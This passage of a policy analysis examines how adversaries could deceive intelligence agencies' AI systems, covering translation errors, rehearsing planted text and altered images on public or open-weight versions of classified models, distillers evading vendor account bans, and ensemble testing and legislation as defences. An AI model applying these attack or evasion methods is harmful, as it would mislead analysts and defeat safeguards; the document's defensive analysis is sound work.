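A modern translation model splits a foreign sentence into short pieces and converts them into numbers. It then writes the English one piece at a time, choosing a likely next piece based on the foreign sentence and the English so far. General-purpose language models translate in much the same way. Because the method favours likely wording, the English usually reads smoothly even where the model has mistranslated the original. If a dockworker calls a landing ship by a local word the model hasn't learned, the model will probably write "boat" or "barge" rather than leave a gap.

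Small translation errors, such as a missing "not" or a wrong date, quantity or name, can change or reverse the meaning of a message. Ambiguity in the original can also be lost. Some languages let a speaker leave out the subject of a sentence, but English normally requires one. A model that translates "will sail on Friday" therefore has to add a subject, which could be the writer, the captain or the whole fleet, and the translation looks certain even though the original was ambiguous.

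The mistake then affects triage, where software or an analyst decides which messages deserve attention. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 messages, of which 100 are important, and translation errors make 2 per cent of the important messages look routine and 2 per cent of the routine ones look important. The system flags 98 important messages and 198 routine ones. A linguist who reads the flagged messages will quickly find the 198 errors. But the two important messages that look routine are among the 9,704 that nobody plans to read.

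The agency will therefore find nearly all of its harmless translation errors but almost none of the harmful ones. A linguist who reread 500 randomly chosen unflagged messages would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding either of the two harmful errors. Staff may also draw the wrong lesson, because the errors they see all exaggerate the importance of a message. If they respond by making the filter stricter, it will hide more of the harmful errors.

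Messages that pass triage go to the summariser, which may have only the English text. It can detect that two translated posts contradict each other, but it can't determine whether the dockworkers disagreed or the translation was wrong. If the ships are staying in nine translated posts and leaving in the tenth, the summariser may reasonably leave out the tenth, even though it could be the only correct translation.

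One common check is to translate the English back and compare the result with the original. This catches garbled sentences, but it can miss a mistranslated word if the model makes the same mistake in reverse. For example, if the model translates the dialect word for a landing ship as "barge" and then translates "barge" back into that dialect word, the result matches the original and the check misses the error.

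### One model or several for translation

The CIA's AI projects have included translation, but an agency may not need a separate product for it. The language models on classified networks can also translate, so one model could turn a message into English, rate its importance and summarise it. This saves money and keeps the text on one system. However, if the model handles a dialect poorly, every step is affected, and asking it to check its own translation may only confirm the mistake.

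Using two models from different developers to translate the same text should help most with widely used languages, where both have learned from large amounts of varied text. It is likely to help less with rare languages and dialects that have little text online, because developers tend to train on the same few websites and books, and their models may share the gaps and mistakes in that material.

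Four models shared mistakes in the test on writing systems, which gives this concern some support, but the test didn't measure how often they would mistranslate the same sentence.

Models may also share errors if one was trained on material the other translated. DeepSeek's models translated some of Nemotron's training examples. If they regularly misused a Korean word, Nemotron could have learned the same misuse. An agency that checked one model's Korean translation against the other's would then see them agree. A linguist, or a model trained mainly on text by native speakers, would be a better check.

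One way to fill such gaps may be to train a model on intercepts, as Israel's Unit 8200 did with Arabic conversations. These probably contain far more everyday speech than published Arabic does. But few agencies have a comparable collection for every language they monitor, and training on intercepts brings back the risk that the model will reveal secrets to people who aren't cleared to see them.

Human linguists also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or come from another region, but they can mark a word as uncertain or ask a colleague who grew up near the port. An agency can keep some of this benefit by storing the original beside the translation and sending doubtful passages to a person. Doubtful passages are again hard to identify, because fluent English gives the reader few clues.

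Translation errors can also mislead imagery analysts. The NGA's foundation data include geographic names, and many places share a name or have several English spellings. If a translated post names the wrong port, an analyst may request a satellite picture of that port, correctly see no ships there, and wrongly conclude that the report of a fleet was false. A multimodal system that combines text reports with imagery could make the same mistake before an analyst sees either the text or the imagery.

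## What the public version reveals about the classified one

If a translation model turns a dockworker's dialect word for "landing ship" into "barge", a foreign navy can exploit the mistake only if it knows about it. Without access to the agency's model, the navy can still test the publicly sold version for such mistakes. Its findings are useful to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Vendors publish little about how the versions differ, so most of the evidence comes from court filings, product announcements and experiments on other models.

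### Three degrees of access

An adversary has the most freedom when an agency runs an open-weight model exactly as the developer published it. The adversary can download the same weights, run them on its own computers without any vendor seeing its tests, and calculate how each small change to a picture would affect the model's answer.

If the agency runs a closed model that is also sold to the public, an adversary can send documents to the same model and read its answers, but can't inspect its weights or activations. The adversary also needs an account, and the vendor may notice what it is doing.

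In other cases the adversary can reach only a model related to the agency's, such as an earlier release, a copy trained by distillation, or the public model from which the vendor made the government version. An input that works on the related model may fail on the agency's. In Qian and Kang's comparison, altered pictures worked much less often on other image encoders than on the one they were made for. A government version is probably much more similar to the public model it was made from than those encoders are to one another, so more inputs should work on both.

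### Open-weight models on classified networks

The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 made possible the closest match between public and classified models, because they included open-source suppliers. Emil Michael told Breaking Defense that using such suppliers was "a new effort here at the department". The War Department announcement names Nvidia and Reflection among the eight companies but none of their models. TechSpot linked Nvidia's agreement to its Nemotron models but described Reflection only as part of a push towards open-source models, so it is unclear which Reflection model the Pentagon will use, or whether it has chosen one.

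Nemotron is unusually open because NVIDIA (2026) publishes the training data and methods as well as the weights. An adversary can therefore look for gaps in what the model learned, such as a dialect that rarely appears in the data, before testing the model.

The adversary would still have to guess which Nemotron model an agency runs. NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June and a much smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 11 August. Both came out after the Pentagon signed its agreement, so classified networks may have an older model, one of these, or several. But an adversary can download every release and test the same document on each.

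An exact match between the public and classified models may also not last. NVIDIA says agencies can use Palantir's new system for air-gapped networks to train Nemotron on their own data and keep improving it with user feedback. After that, outsiders can download only the version the agency started from. Continual training also creates a risk that a static model doesn't have. If nobody removes a false document before the next round of training, the model may learn the falsehood, and deleting the document later won't undo that.

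NVIDIA argues that openness improves security because independent researchers can find weaknesses that a single organisation would miss. This is an advantage over a closed model, whose flaws an adversary might find first. But an agency benefits only if someone transfers the fix across the air gap, and until then adversaries can also read the published finding.

### Government versions of closed models

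The best-documented government version is Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March over the company's designation as a supply chain risk, describes the model as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Claude Gov therefore almost certainly shares most of its training with the Claude that anyone can buy.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material, is better at understanding intelligence and defence documents and interpreting cybersecurity data, and is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security. A person familiar with the product said that it can run on top-secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security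 focus* (2025).

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, so these details are now mainly evidence of how a vendor adapts a commercial model for classified work. Other vendors may change their models more or less than Anthropic did.

Less is known about ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Vincent quotes the Pentagon as saying ChatGPT Mil "brings a familiar commercial experience" to GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls both products custom variants, but doesn't say whether OpenAI or xAI changed the weights. A "variant" could be the ordinary model on separate servers, with its own instructions and a promise not to train on users' data. Both products run on an unclassified site, and the companies may supply something different to Maven.

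### Comparing the two versions part by part

An adversary who rehearses an attack on the public version is testing a whole system, some parts of which are more likely than others to match the agency's. The judgements in the table are based mostly on Claude Gov.

| Part | Is it likely to be the same? | How a difference would affect rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | Almost certainly | The public model would be no better a guide than an unrelated one |
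| Image encoder | Probably | Altered pictures would fail more often |
| Fine-tuning | No for Claude Gov, unknown for others | Some mistakes would be gone, especially in areas the vendor retrained |
| Refusal rules | No for Claude Gov, unknown for others | The public model might refuse a document that the agency's model would summarise |
| System instructions | No | Commands planted in a document might work on only one version |
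| Connected data | No | The adversary couldn't tell what the model would read beside its document |
| Version date | Often not | The adversary might practise on the wrong release |
| Software and people | Software partly, people no | The adversary couldn't rehearse the final human check |

Base training is the most expensive part of a model to change, and a vendor has little reason to repeat it for one customer. The evidence on image encoders is less direct. None of the improvements Anthropic lists for Claude Gov concerns pictures, though the list may be incomplete. If Anthropic did not change the encoder, a picture that misleads the public Claude should usually mislead Claude Gov too, because altered pictures mislead a model mainly through their effect on the encoder.

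The public version of Claude is a less reliable guide to Claude Gov's language mistakes. Anthropic says it improved Claude Gov in the languages its customers care about, which are also the ones where an adversary would most want to find a mistake. The public model may still mistranslate a dialect word as "barge" when Claude Gov translates it correctly. Anthropic hasn't said which languages it improved or by how much, so an adversary couldn't tell which of the public model's mistakes remain in Claude Gov.

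The different refusal rules of the public and classified models could also mislead the adversary. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid civilian users from analysing foreign intelligence, while an addendum for government customers allows it if the information was lawfully collected. Suppose a navy gives the public model a false report about missile deliveries, and the model declines to discuss it. The refusal doesn't show how Claude Gov would summarise the report, but the navy might wrongly conclude that Claude Gov would discard it.

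The platform's instructions probably matter more for text than for pictures. An instruction to ignore commands inside documents could stop a planted sentence that worked in an adversary's tests, but it would do little about an altered picture that the encoder has already misread. The instructions are private, but an adversary could build a rough imitation of the system from commercial parts, such as document search software, and fill it with documents of its own.

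Even a perfect imitation of the agency's system would not always give the same answer. Anthropic told the court that a model can respond differently to the same prompt because it draws each response from a range of probable ones. A rehearsal on the public model therefore estimates how often a document will mislead it. If the document succeeded 20 times out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

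### Old versions on sealed networks

A model on a sealed network can fall several releases behind the public one. AIChief reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a court declaration that Anthropic could not push updates to Claude on air-gapped systems and that the Pentagon would have to approve and install any change. When Anthropic sued in March, its newest Opus model was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By August it had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so a copy installed in February and never updated would have been at least three releases behind.

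This helps the agency only if the adversary can't get the old release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6 remained available for months. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Anthropic's newer Fable model and went back to Opus 4.6 because they judged the older model's safeguards weaker. Adversaries can also switch to new releases quickly. When Anthropic launched a model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

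An agency that still uses an old release can't rely on the vendor withdrawing it from sale. An adversary that tested documents on the release while it was publicly available still has the results, and they stay accurate for as long as the agency keeps the same weights. On the public service, such results go out of date with each update.

### Whether weaknesses survive retraining

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model with examples from a limited area, so the model should process unrelated inputs much as before. A weakness in reading harbour pictures is likely to survive fine-tuning on intelligence reports, while a tendency to misunderstand a dialect may disappear after fine-tuning on that dialect. Outsiders can't check this on Claude Gov, but experiments on other models give a rough idea of how much survives.

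When Schaeffer and colleagues tested four closely related multimodal models, an image made to attack one model kept roughly 35 to 60 per cent of its effect on the others. Further training of a single model gradually stopped such an image from working. Fine-tuning can evidently remove a weakness unintentionally, although these images had to change the model's behaviour across many requests, which is harder than making it misread one picture.

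Retraining aimed at the weakness can work much better. For example, pictures made to mislead the ordinary CLIP encoder almost never worked on hardened encoders. Anthropic mentions no such hardening in its announcement of Claude Gov. It says the model underwent the same safety testing as its other models, which suggests weaknesses those tests miss would be in both Claude Gov and the public models.

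Jia and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how often an attack that works on one model also works on its successor. They altered their pictures using only open encoders, so the same pictures could be used against every commercial model. Their best method misled Claude Opus 4.8 with 82.2 per cent of the pictures and Opus 5 with 75.6 per cent. These shares add up to 157.8 per cent, so if both models were tested on the same set, at least 57.8 per cent of the pictures misled both. In that case, between 70 and 92 per cent of the pictures that misled Opus 4.8 also misled Opus 5. The same calculation gives 45 to 88 per cent for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

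These ranges may be too high for an adversary who tailors pictures to one release, because some would depend on that release's quirks. They also don't apply to planted text, which a vendor can sometimes counter with a new filter. But for pictures, updating a commercial model seems to leave a large share of the weaknesses in place.

### Restrictions on public services

Vendors try to keep foreign governments off their services. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It looks for signs that an account belongs to a reseller or operates from an unsupported country such as Russia or Iran, and can then require the user to prove their identity. It also uses classifiers to search traffic for suspicious patterns.

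People have evaded these controls on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude for distillation. In September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The reported figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi total about 190 million exchanges between March and July.

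The developers mostly used proxy services, companies that resell access to American models. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use login keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling this theft, and it supports the export controls that such reports help justify. China has rejected the accusations, and Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. But Anthropic had the traffic records, and US officials have made similar accusations.

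An adversary who only wants to rehearse a deception needs far less access. According to the NIST taxonomy, defeating a classifier typically took fewer than 1,000 queries. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million messages a day, or about 860 each. At that rate, one account could send 1,000 queries in a little over a day. Misleading a language model may take more queries than that, but it is very unlikely to take millions.

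Small numbers of requests are also harder to detect. Anthropic recognises distillation partly by its volume and repetition, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one request. A few hundred requests to summarise shipping news would look much like an insurance company's normal use.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, which it writes before it answers. Distillers want this reasoning because it is good training material. Someone rehearsing a deception does not need it, since a wrong ship count in the final answer shows that the deception worked. The new defences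 may therefore be much less effective against rehearsal than against distillation.

Keeping a model off general sale appears to work better against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, even though they are among its most capable models.

A public service is also a risky place for a spy agency to practise, because the vendor can read what users type. Three Iranian groups that produced propaganda with Claude used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to conceal themselves, but named their own institutions and roles in their conversations. Anthropic identified them, closed their accounts and passed on what it had learned. An agency that rehearsed a deception on a public service might reveal its plans to the Americans. That is a strong reason to use downloaded weights instead.

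### What an adversary can't rehearse

Sceptics can point out that misleading a model is only one step in misleading an agency. The adversary doesn't know which release the agency runs, what instructions the platform adds, or what other evidence the analyst has. It also doesn't get immediate feedback from the agency's system, as a customer does from the public service.

Every step of the plan has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In the port example, suppose the search has a 50 per cent chance of retrieving the planted post, and the classified model has a 60 per cent chance of misreading it the way the public one did. Suppose also a 50 per cent chance that no satellite picture or informant contradicts the result, and a 50 per cent chance that the analyst doesn't open the original. The plan then works 7.5 per cent of the time, although it might have worked every time in rehearsal.

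Posts take little effort, however, so the navy can plant more than one. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79 per cent. But if each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the operation, the overall chance of exposure is about 64 per cent. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, either, because they would all face the same model and instructions, so all 20 will fail if the agency's version lacks the weakness.

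An adversary doesn't always need to rehearse a deception on the public model. A plausible lie about a sailing date can succeed even if the model works perfectly. Rehearsal adds most when a trick would get past the model but not a person, such as a photograph altered so that the model misreads it, though a person would still see a full harbour. These tricks fail as soon as somebody looks at the original, so the case for doubting that rehearsal matters much is strong for an agency whose analysts regularly do that. It is weaker for automated triage, where an adversary only needs to make a message look dull enough that nobody opens it.

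### Recorded cases

Foreign governments and people linked to them already use American models for work similar to an intelligence analyst's. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises cases from Anthropic's September report. In Mali, a consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile phone data. In China, a single office with an AI assistant replaced many teams of analysts gathering intelligence on religious affairs, and it produces thousands of investigations a month. Staff who do this work every day will learn what the model overlooks, even if they never intend to deceive anyone.

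Chinese military researchers have used American models to train their own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside Chinese military networks. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Models trained this way are related to the American ones, and the army can study them in private. However, the researchers said they wanted to build useful tools, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

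Some state-linked groups use commercial models to write the kind of material that intelligence agencies collect. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A network of outlets then repeated the stories, which made them appear independently confirmed. An AI summariser that treats agreement between sources as confirmation could be misled in the same way as a human reader, but the audiences in Anthropic's account are ordinary readers and viewers, not intelligence agencies.

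Two cases come closer to rehearsal. In the first, one of the Chinese developers sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The developer was practicing systematically on a commercial model, but its aim was to copy that model.

In the other case, a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for an opponent's drone vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. The group also used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic doesn't report that the group tried to make the vision system misread anything.

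None of these cases shows a government using a commercial model to practice deceiving an intelligence agency's AI, but the people involved had the access and some of the skills to do so. Vendors' reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because vendors can't see what anyone does with downloaded weights.

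## What using several models and testing them can fix

An adversary who rehearses on downloaded weights leaves no trace, so an agency may get no warning of an attack. One common proposal is to use several models. The agency can let each user choose a model, or it can give the same document to several models and compare their answers.

Having several approved models helps an agency keep working when it loses a supplier. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's newest model in June. Staff with another approved model could have moved their work to it. But having several models does little against a misleading input. If the analyst on duty prefers Grok, and an altered photograph misleads Grok, the four other models on the network don't help, even though they would have described the photograph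 correctly. The analyst can ask another model, but people usually do that when they doubt the first answer, and a fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to doubt it.

Comparing answers can catch the altered photograph if at least one model reads it correctly. The success rate also depends on how the agency combines the answers. Suppose an agency uses three models to detect a landing ship, and a disguise has an independent 30 per cent chance of misleading each one. If a person checks the picture whenever any model reports a ship, the disguise has to mislead all three, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time. If the agency follows the majority, the disguise works 21.6 per cent of the time. If all three models have to report a ship before a person checks, it works 65.7 per cent of the time.

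The first rule is the best for finding hidden ships, but it also makes false alarms the easiest to cause, because an adversary has to mislead only one model to make the agency search for a fleet that doesn't exist.

### What a comparison costs

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about 10,000 reports a day, such as whether the ships are leaving. An adversary has planted 20 reports that mislead the first model but has not tested them on the second. An analyst needs ten minutes to settle each disagreement between the models. The formula for correlated errors gives these results.

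| Error rate of each model | Correlation of errors | Ordinary disagreements per day | Time to settle them | Planted reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1,800 | 300 hours | 18 of 20 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 900 | 150 hours | 9 of 20 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 196 | 33 hours | 10 of 20 |

In the first two rows, the analysts settle 100 ordinary disagreements for every planted report they catch. A higher correlation reduces both numbers proportionally, so the ratio doesn't change. More accurate models lower it to about 20 to 1. An agency therefore shouldn't choose a weak second model only because it makes unusual mistakes, since its staff may stop investigating the disagreements.

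In half of the ordinary disagreements, the first model was wrong, and the analyst corrects a real mistake. The rest are false alarms caused by the second model's errors.

A second model of similar size roughly doubles the computing cost. It adds little delay if both models run at the same time, because the analyst only waits for the slower one. The main expense is staff time. In the second row, settling the disagreements takes almost 19 eight-hour shifts a day.

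An agency could save time by comparing the two models' answers only for reports that support an important judgement. This suits summaries but not triage, where the second model would have to read every message. People, however, would need to read only the messages that the two models ranked very differently.

Longer answers are harder to compare, because two correct summaries will use different words and may emphasise different facts. A third language model could judge whether they agree, but it might share the others' mistakes. Asking each model for specific facts, such as a number of ships or a sailing date, is safer because ordinary software can compare them.

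### Comparisons under attack

The August tests by Jia and colleagues give a rough idea of how well comparing models' answers would work against altered photographs, although the researchers scored each model separately. Their strongest method misled GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 61 to 81 per cent of pictures, depending on the model. If all three models received the same pictures, between 18.2 and 61.4 per cent misled all three, or about 38 per cent if the successes were independent.

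The models would often agree on the same wrong description, because the researchers altered each picture to resemble a specific other photograph. An analyst who compared the answers would then see no conflict. The weakest of the three methods did much worse, misleading all three models with at most 31.5 per cent of its pictures and possibly with none.

An agency can also compare a model's answers to a picture before and after smoothing it with a simple filter. In a smaller test by the same researchers, smoothing stopped at least 25 of every 100 altered pictures from working, and comparing the answers could have revealed many of those. This check requires no new supplier or security approval, but it would raise some false alarms, because smoothing can remove details that a model needs to read an unaltered picture.

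These attackers were not trying to defeat a comparison between models. Experiments suggest that attacks work considerably better when they are prepared against several models at once. Yuan and colleagues misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 far more often when they altered pictures using three open encoders instead of one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed fewer than two wordings per request, on average, to defeat six distilled language models.

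In the older experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, images made to attack eight models failed on models outside that group, which suggests a possible defence. An agency should try to include a model that the adversary can't test attacks on, such as one trained privately on the agency's own material, and keep that model's identity secret.

An agency could also compare an ordinary image encoder with a hardened one. Pictures made to mislead ordinary CLIP almost never worked on hardened versions, so the two would have disagreed about nearly every successful attack. But an adversary who expected a hardened encoder could prepare for it too, so an agency that relies on this comparison should test it with attackers who know how it works.

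### Training models to fail differently

An agency that pays for its own detectors can try to make their errors differ. Cohen and colleagues analyse the simplest method, training each model on a separate sample. If one model has a probability *q* of failing on a certain type of ship, then *t* models trained on independent samples all fail with probability *q*^*t*. If one model has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that three all fail is 0.8 per cent.

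Labelled satellite pictures are expensive, so an agency might have to divide one collection among its contractors. Each model would then learn from fewer pictures and probably make more mistakes alone. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result to show that the division can still pay off. For a collection of *n* examples and a class of models with complexity *d*, two models trained on separate halves fail together at a rate of order

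*d*/*n*.

One model trained on the whole collection can, in the worst case, fail at a rate of order

(*d*/*n*) log(*n*/*d*).

The comparison assumes that some model in the class would make no mistakes at all, which is unlikely for satellite pictures.

Dividing the pictures among several models can't help them recognize a ship that appears in none of the pictures. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the hardest cases, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of joint failure to *γ* grows at least in proportion to log(1/*γ*). This logarithm triples when *γ* falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The theory also doesn't account for an attacker. Models trained on different pictures may miss different rare ships but still respond in the same way to a deliberately altered picture.

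### Checks that don't rely on a similar model

Other sensors, such as radar or radio receivers, force an adversary to mount a second deception. An agency should compare their results with the photographs before a language model summarises them, because the summary might leave out the source that disagrees. But extra sensors cost money, and a suitable satellite may not be overhead when the analyst needs one.

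Source vetting examines where a report came from. An analyst can ask whether the account existed before the fleet arrived, whether its owner could have seen the quay, and whether earlier posts proved correct. These questions work even when a planted post is a lie that every model would translate and summarise accurately. Vetting can also trace ten articles back to one original post, so the software doesn't count them as ten confirmations. It is weaker against an honest dockworker who saw a decoy, or an informant whom the other side has secretly recruited.

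People can open originals at random instead of waiting for an alarm. If a model misreads 1 per cent of all pictures, a person who checks 300 random ones, or ten a day for a month, has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. But if an adversary plants one altered picture among every 10,000, the same 300 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose a general weakness in a model, but they will probably miss a rare, targeted deception. To catch that, people have to open the originals behind the judgements that matter most.

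### The case for one well-tested model

Using one model everywhere also has advantages. Suppose an agency has 800 hours for testing, and a weakness takes 200 hours to find on average. If the testers spend all 800 hours on one model, they have about a 98 per cent chance of finding it. If they divide the time equally among eight models, each with such a weakness, the chance of finding it in any given model is about 39 per cent. Once they find a weakness in a shared model, one correction can protect every office that uses it.

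Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring. When every firm uses one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, so discrimination is easier to find and remove. With many algorithms, the result also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first. A mistake in an intelligence report that has passed through three companies' models is also hard to trace, since any of the models could have introduced it.

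A large vendor can also spend more on security than an agency or a small company, and it sees attempted attacks from many customers. Spreading the government's business over eight vendors could mean buying from some that can't afford a serious testing team.

The main weakness of this argument is that testing never finds every flaw, and any that testers miss are present in every office. Fixing a model is also less dependable than fixing ordinary software, because retraining may stop one input from misleading the model while similar inputs still do, and each sealed network needs its own update.

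The argument for using one model is strongest if the alternatives share its weaknesses. An agency that buys eight closely related models pays for eight approvals and divides its testers' time, yet gets little protection. It can reduce the waste by testing one model thoroughly and then trying every successful attack on the other seven. This takes much less work than searching each model for weaknesses from the beginning, and it shows directly which ones they share.

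As a compromise, agencies could share an ensemble of the kind Hedden and Raghavan describe for hiring, which would give them one system to inspect with several models inside it. Hedden and Raghavan caution that combining the algorithms may not be practical. On classified networks, every model in the ensemble would need approval, and the software that combines their answers would become a weakness that all the agencies share.

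### Section 6603

Congress has required common tests for some of these models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision, which is in the same defence act as section 6602 on sharing AI systems. Under the provision, the director of national intelligence must apply the intelligence community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models on classified systems. This clause may not cover a vendor's government version, such as Claude Gov, which is not generally available to the public, though the ordinary policies on AI could.

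The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the director chooses, must also set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The standards must include benchmarks for common uses, among them machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The law lists nine qualities to test, including performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness. It does not list resistance to deliberate deception, but officials could include it under safety or trustworthiness.

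The standards could help reveal shared weaknesses if agencies keep the result for each test item. Suppose two translation models are tested on the same 1,000 sentences and each gets 50 wrong. Both score 95 per cent, whether they fail on the same 50 sentences or on different ones. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on only two or three sentences. An agency that saves only the scores can't tell these cases apart, and the law does not require a comparison.

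Another clause calls for standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can evaluate models before buying them. Testers could run a candidate there alongside the models an agency already has. The section applies only to the intelligence community, so it covers the NSA and the NGA, for example, but not a regional military command that uses Maven.

Section 6603 sets no deadline for the testing standards. The Senate's bill for the following year would require regular reviews of the testing methods and benchmarks each agency uses, but that provision doesn't show whether the community-wide standards exist yet.

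The committees that negotiated the 2026 act want agencies to keep testing vendors' AI in real-world conditions after buying it and to set conditions for retraining or retiring it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. They also want agencies to document where a system's training data came from, as far as that information is readily available. These records could show that two products learned from the same source, which would help testers decide where to look for weaknesses, though the records would not detect the weaknesses themselves.

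The committees also think that agencies should try to examine the training data, labelling methods and weights of systems they are considering, though the statement presents this only as their view. Such an examination is practical for an open model such as Nemotron, but for a closed model the agency needs the vendor's cooperation.

### The Senate's proposals for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) contains several proposals on AI security. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2026. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July.

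Negotiators released their final defence bill on 8 December, and one of its nine divisions is an intelligence authorisation act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Some sections of the Senate's version may not have survived the negotiations. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Rules Committee would consider the bill the next day, but that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. The proposals were therefore not yet law.

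Section 701 of the bill would create a three-year pilot programme at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The NSA would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers that serve an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. The threats include sabotage of training data, attempts to copy models and other malicious activity against AI systems. Developers could send information back, and the bill would exempt it from public disclosure.

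The programme could reveal a shared weakness if two companies reported that the same planted text had misled their models. The NSA could then bring several developers together to discuss the case. But the programme would not test models, and the bill forbids using it to set standards for developers. It would also depend on somebody noticing the attack, which vendors can't do on sealed networks.

Section 704 has the best chance of detecting shared weaknesses. It would require the same NSA centre to offer academic and private researchers a secure, subsidised test-bed for studying models before deployment. Other federal agencies could use it at cost. Researchers could give the same altered picture to several companies' models and record which ones failed together. Outsiders can otherwise run this test only through the companies' public services.

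The terms of access limit this testing. Each vendor would have to consent to tests of its closed model, and a vendor whose model performed badly might refuse. The bill doesn't call for comparisons between models. It protects researchers' freedom to publish unless publication would reveal classified or proprietary information, so a vendor could still object to the release of successful attacks on its product.

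Section 708 would direct IARPA, the intelligence community's agency for high-risk research, to study what happens when an adversary's AI system interacts directly with an intelligence agency's. IARPA would begin within 90 days of enactment if Congress provided the money. It would stage demonstrations in isolated test systems and report the vulnerabilities to Congress and all the intelligence agencies.

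Unlike a planted letter, an adversary's AI agent can change its approach after every reply from an agency's AI agent, so IARPA's research would cover a partly different threat. The research would reveal shared weaknesses only if the researchers repeated their attacks on several systems. The briefings would then be valuable, because an agency could learn that a flaw in another agency's system also affected its own.

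Section 710 would require the NSA's director to evaluate how well the Vulnerabilities Equities Process identifies AI vulnerabilities and to report to Congress, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Through this process, officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered vulnerability or keep it secret for the government's own use.

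Such a review could change how the government handles shared weaknesses, though it would not find them. Suppose the NSA discovers an alteration that makes many image encoders overlook ships. If the NSA keeps the discovery secret, it might use the alteration to hide American ships from foreign analysts. But American agencies with related encoders would remain exposed, and several vendors would go on selling vulnerable products. A flaw is more valuable to both sides when more models share it, so officials would need to know how widely it is shared before deciding whether to keep it secret.

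Section 706 of the bill would also require intelligence that could help select targets for lethal attacks to carry a lasting label naming the model and the task it performed. A reader who saw the same model named on two reports would know not to treat them as fully independent. But readers could not tell from the labels whether two differently named models had learned from the same teacher model.

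The bill would also end the intelligence community's Foreign Languages Program, including its education partnerships. The committee's report lists it among offices and programmes to abolish but doesn't discuss translation. Agencies could still recruit and train linguists themselves, but if they ended up with fewer, they would be less able to find the mistakes that several translation models share.

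### Voluntary testing by the NSA

The June 2026 executive order on voluntary early access already gives the NSA a part in testing commercial models. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the NSA, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST among the bodies the order directs to act.

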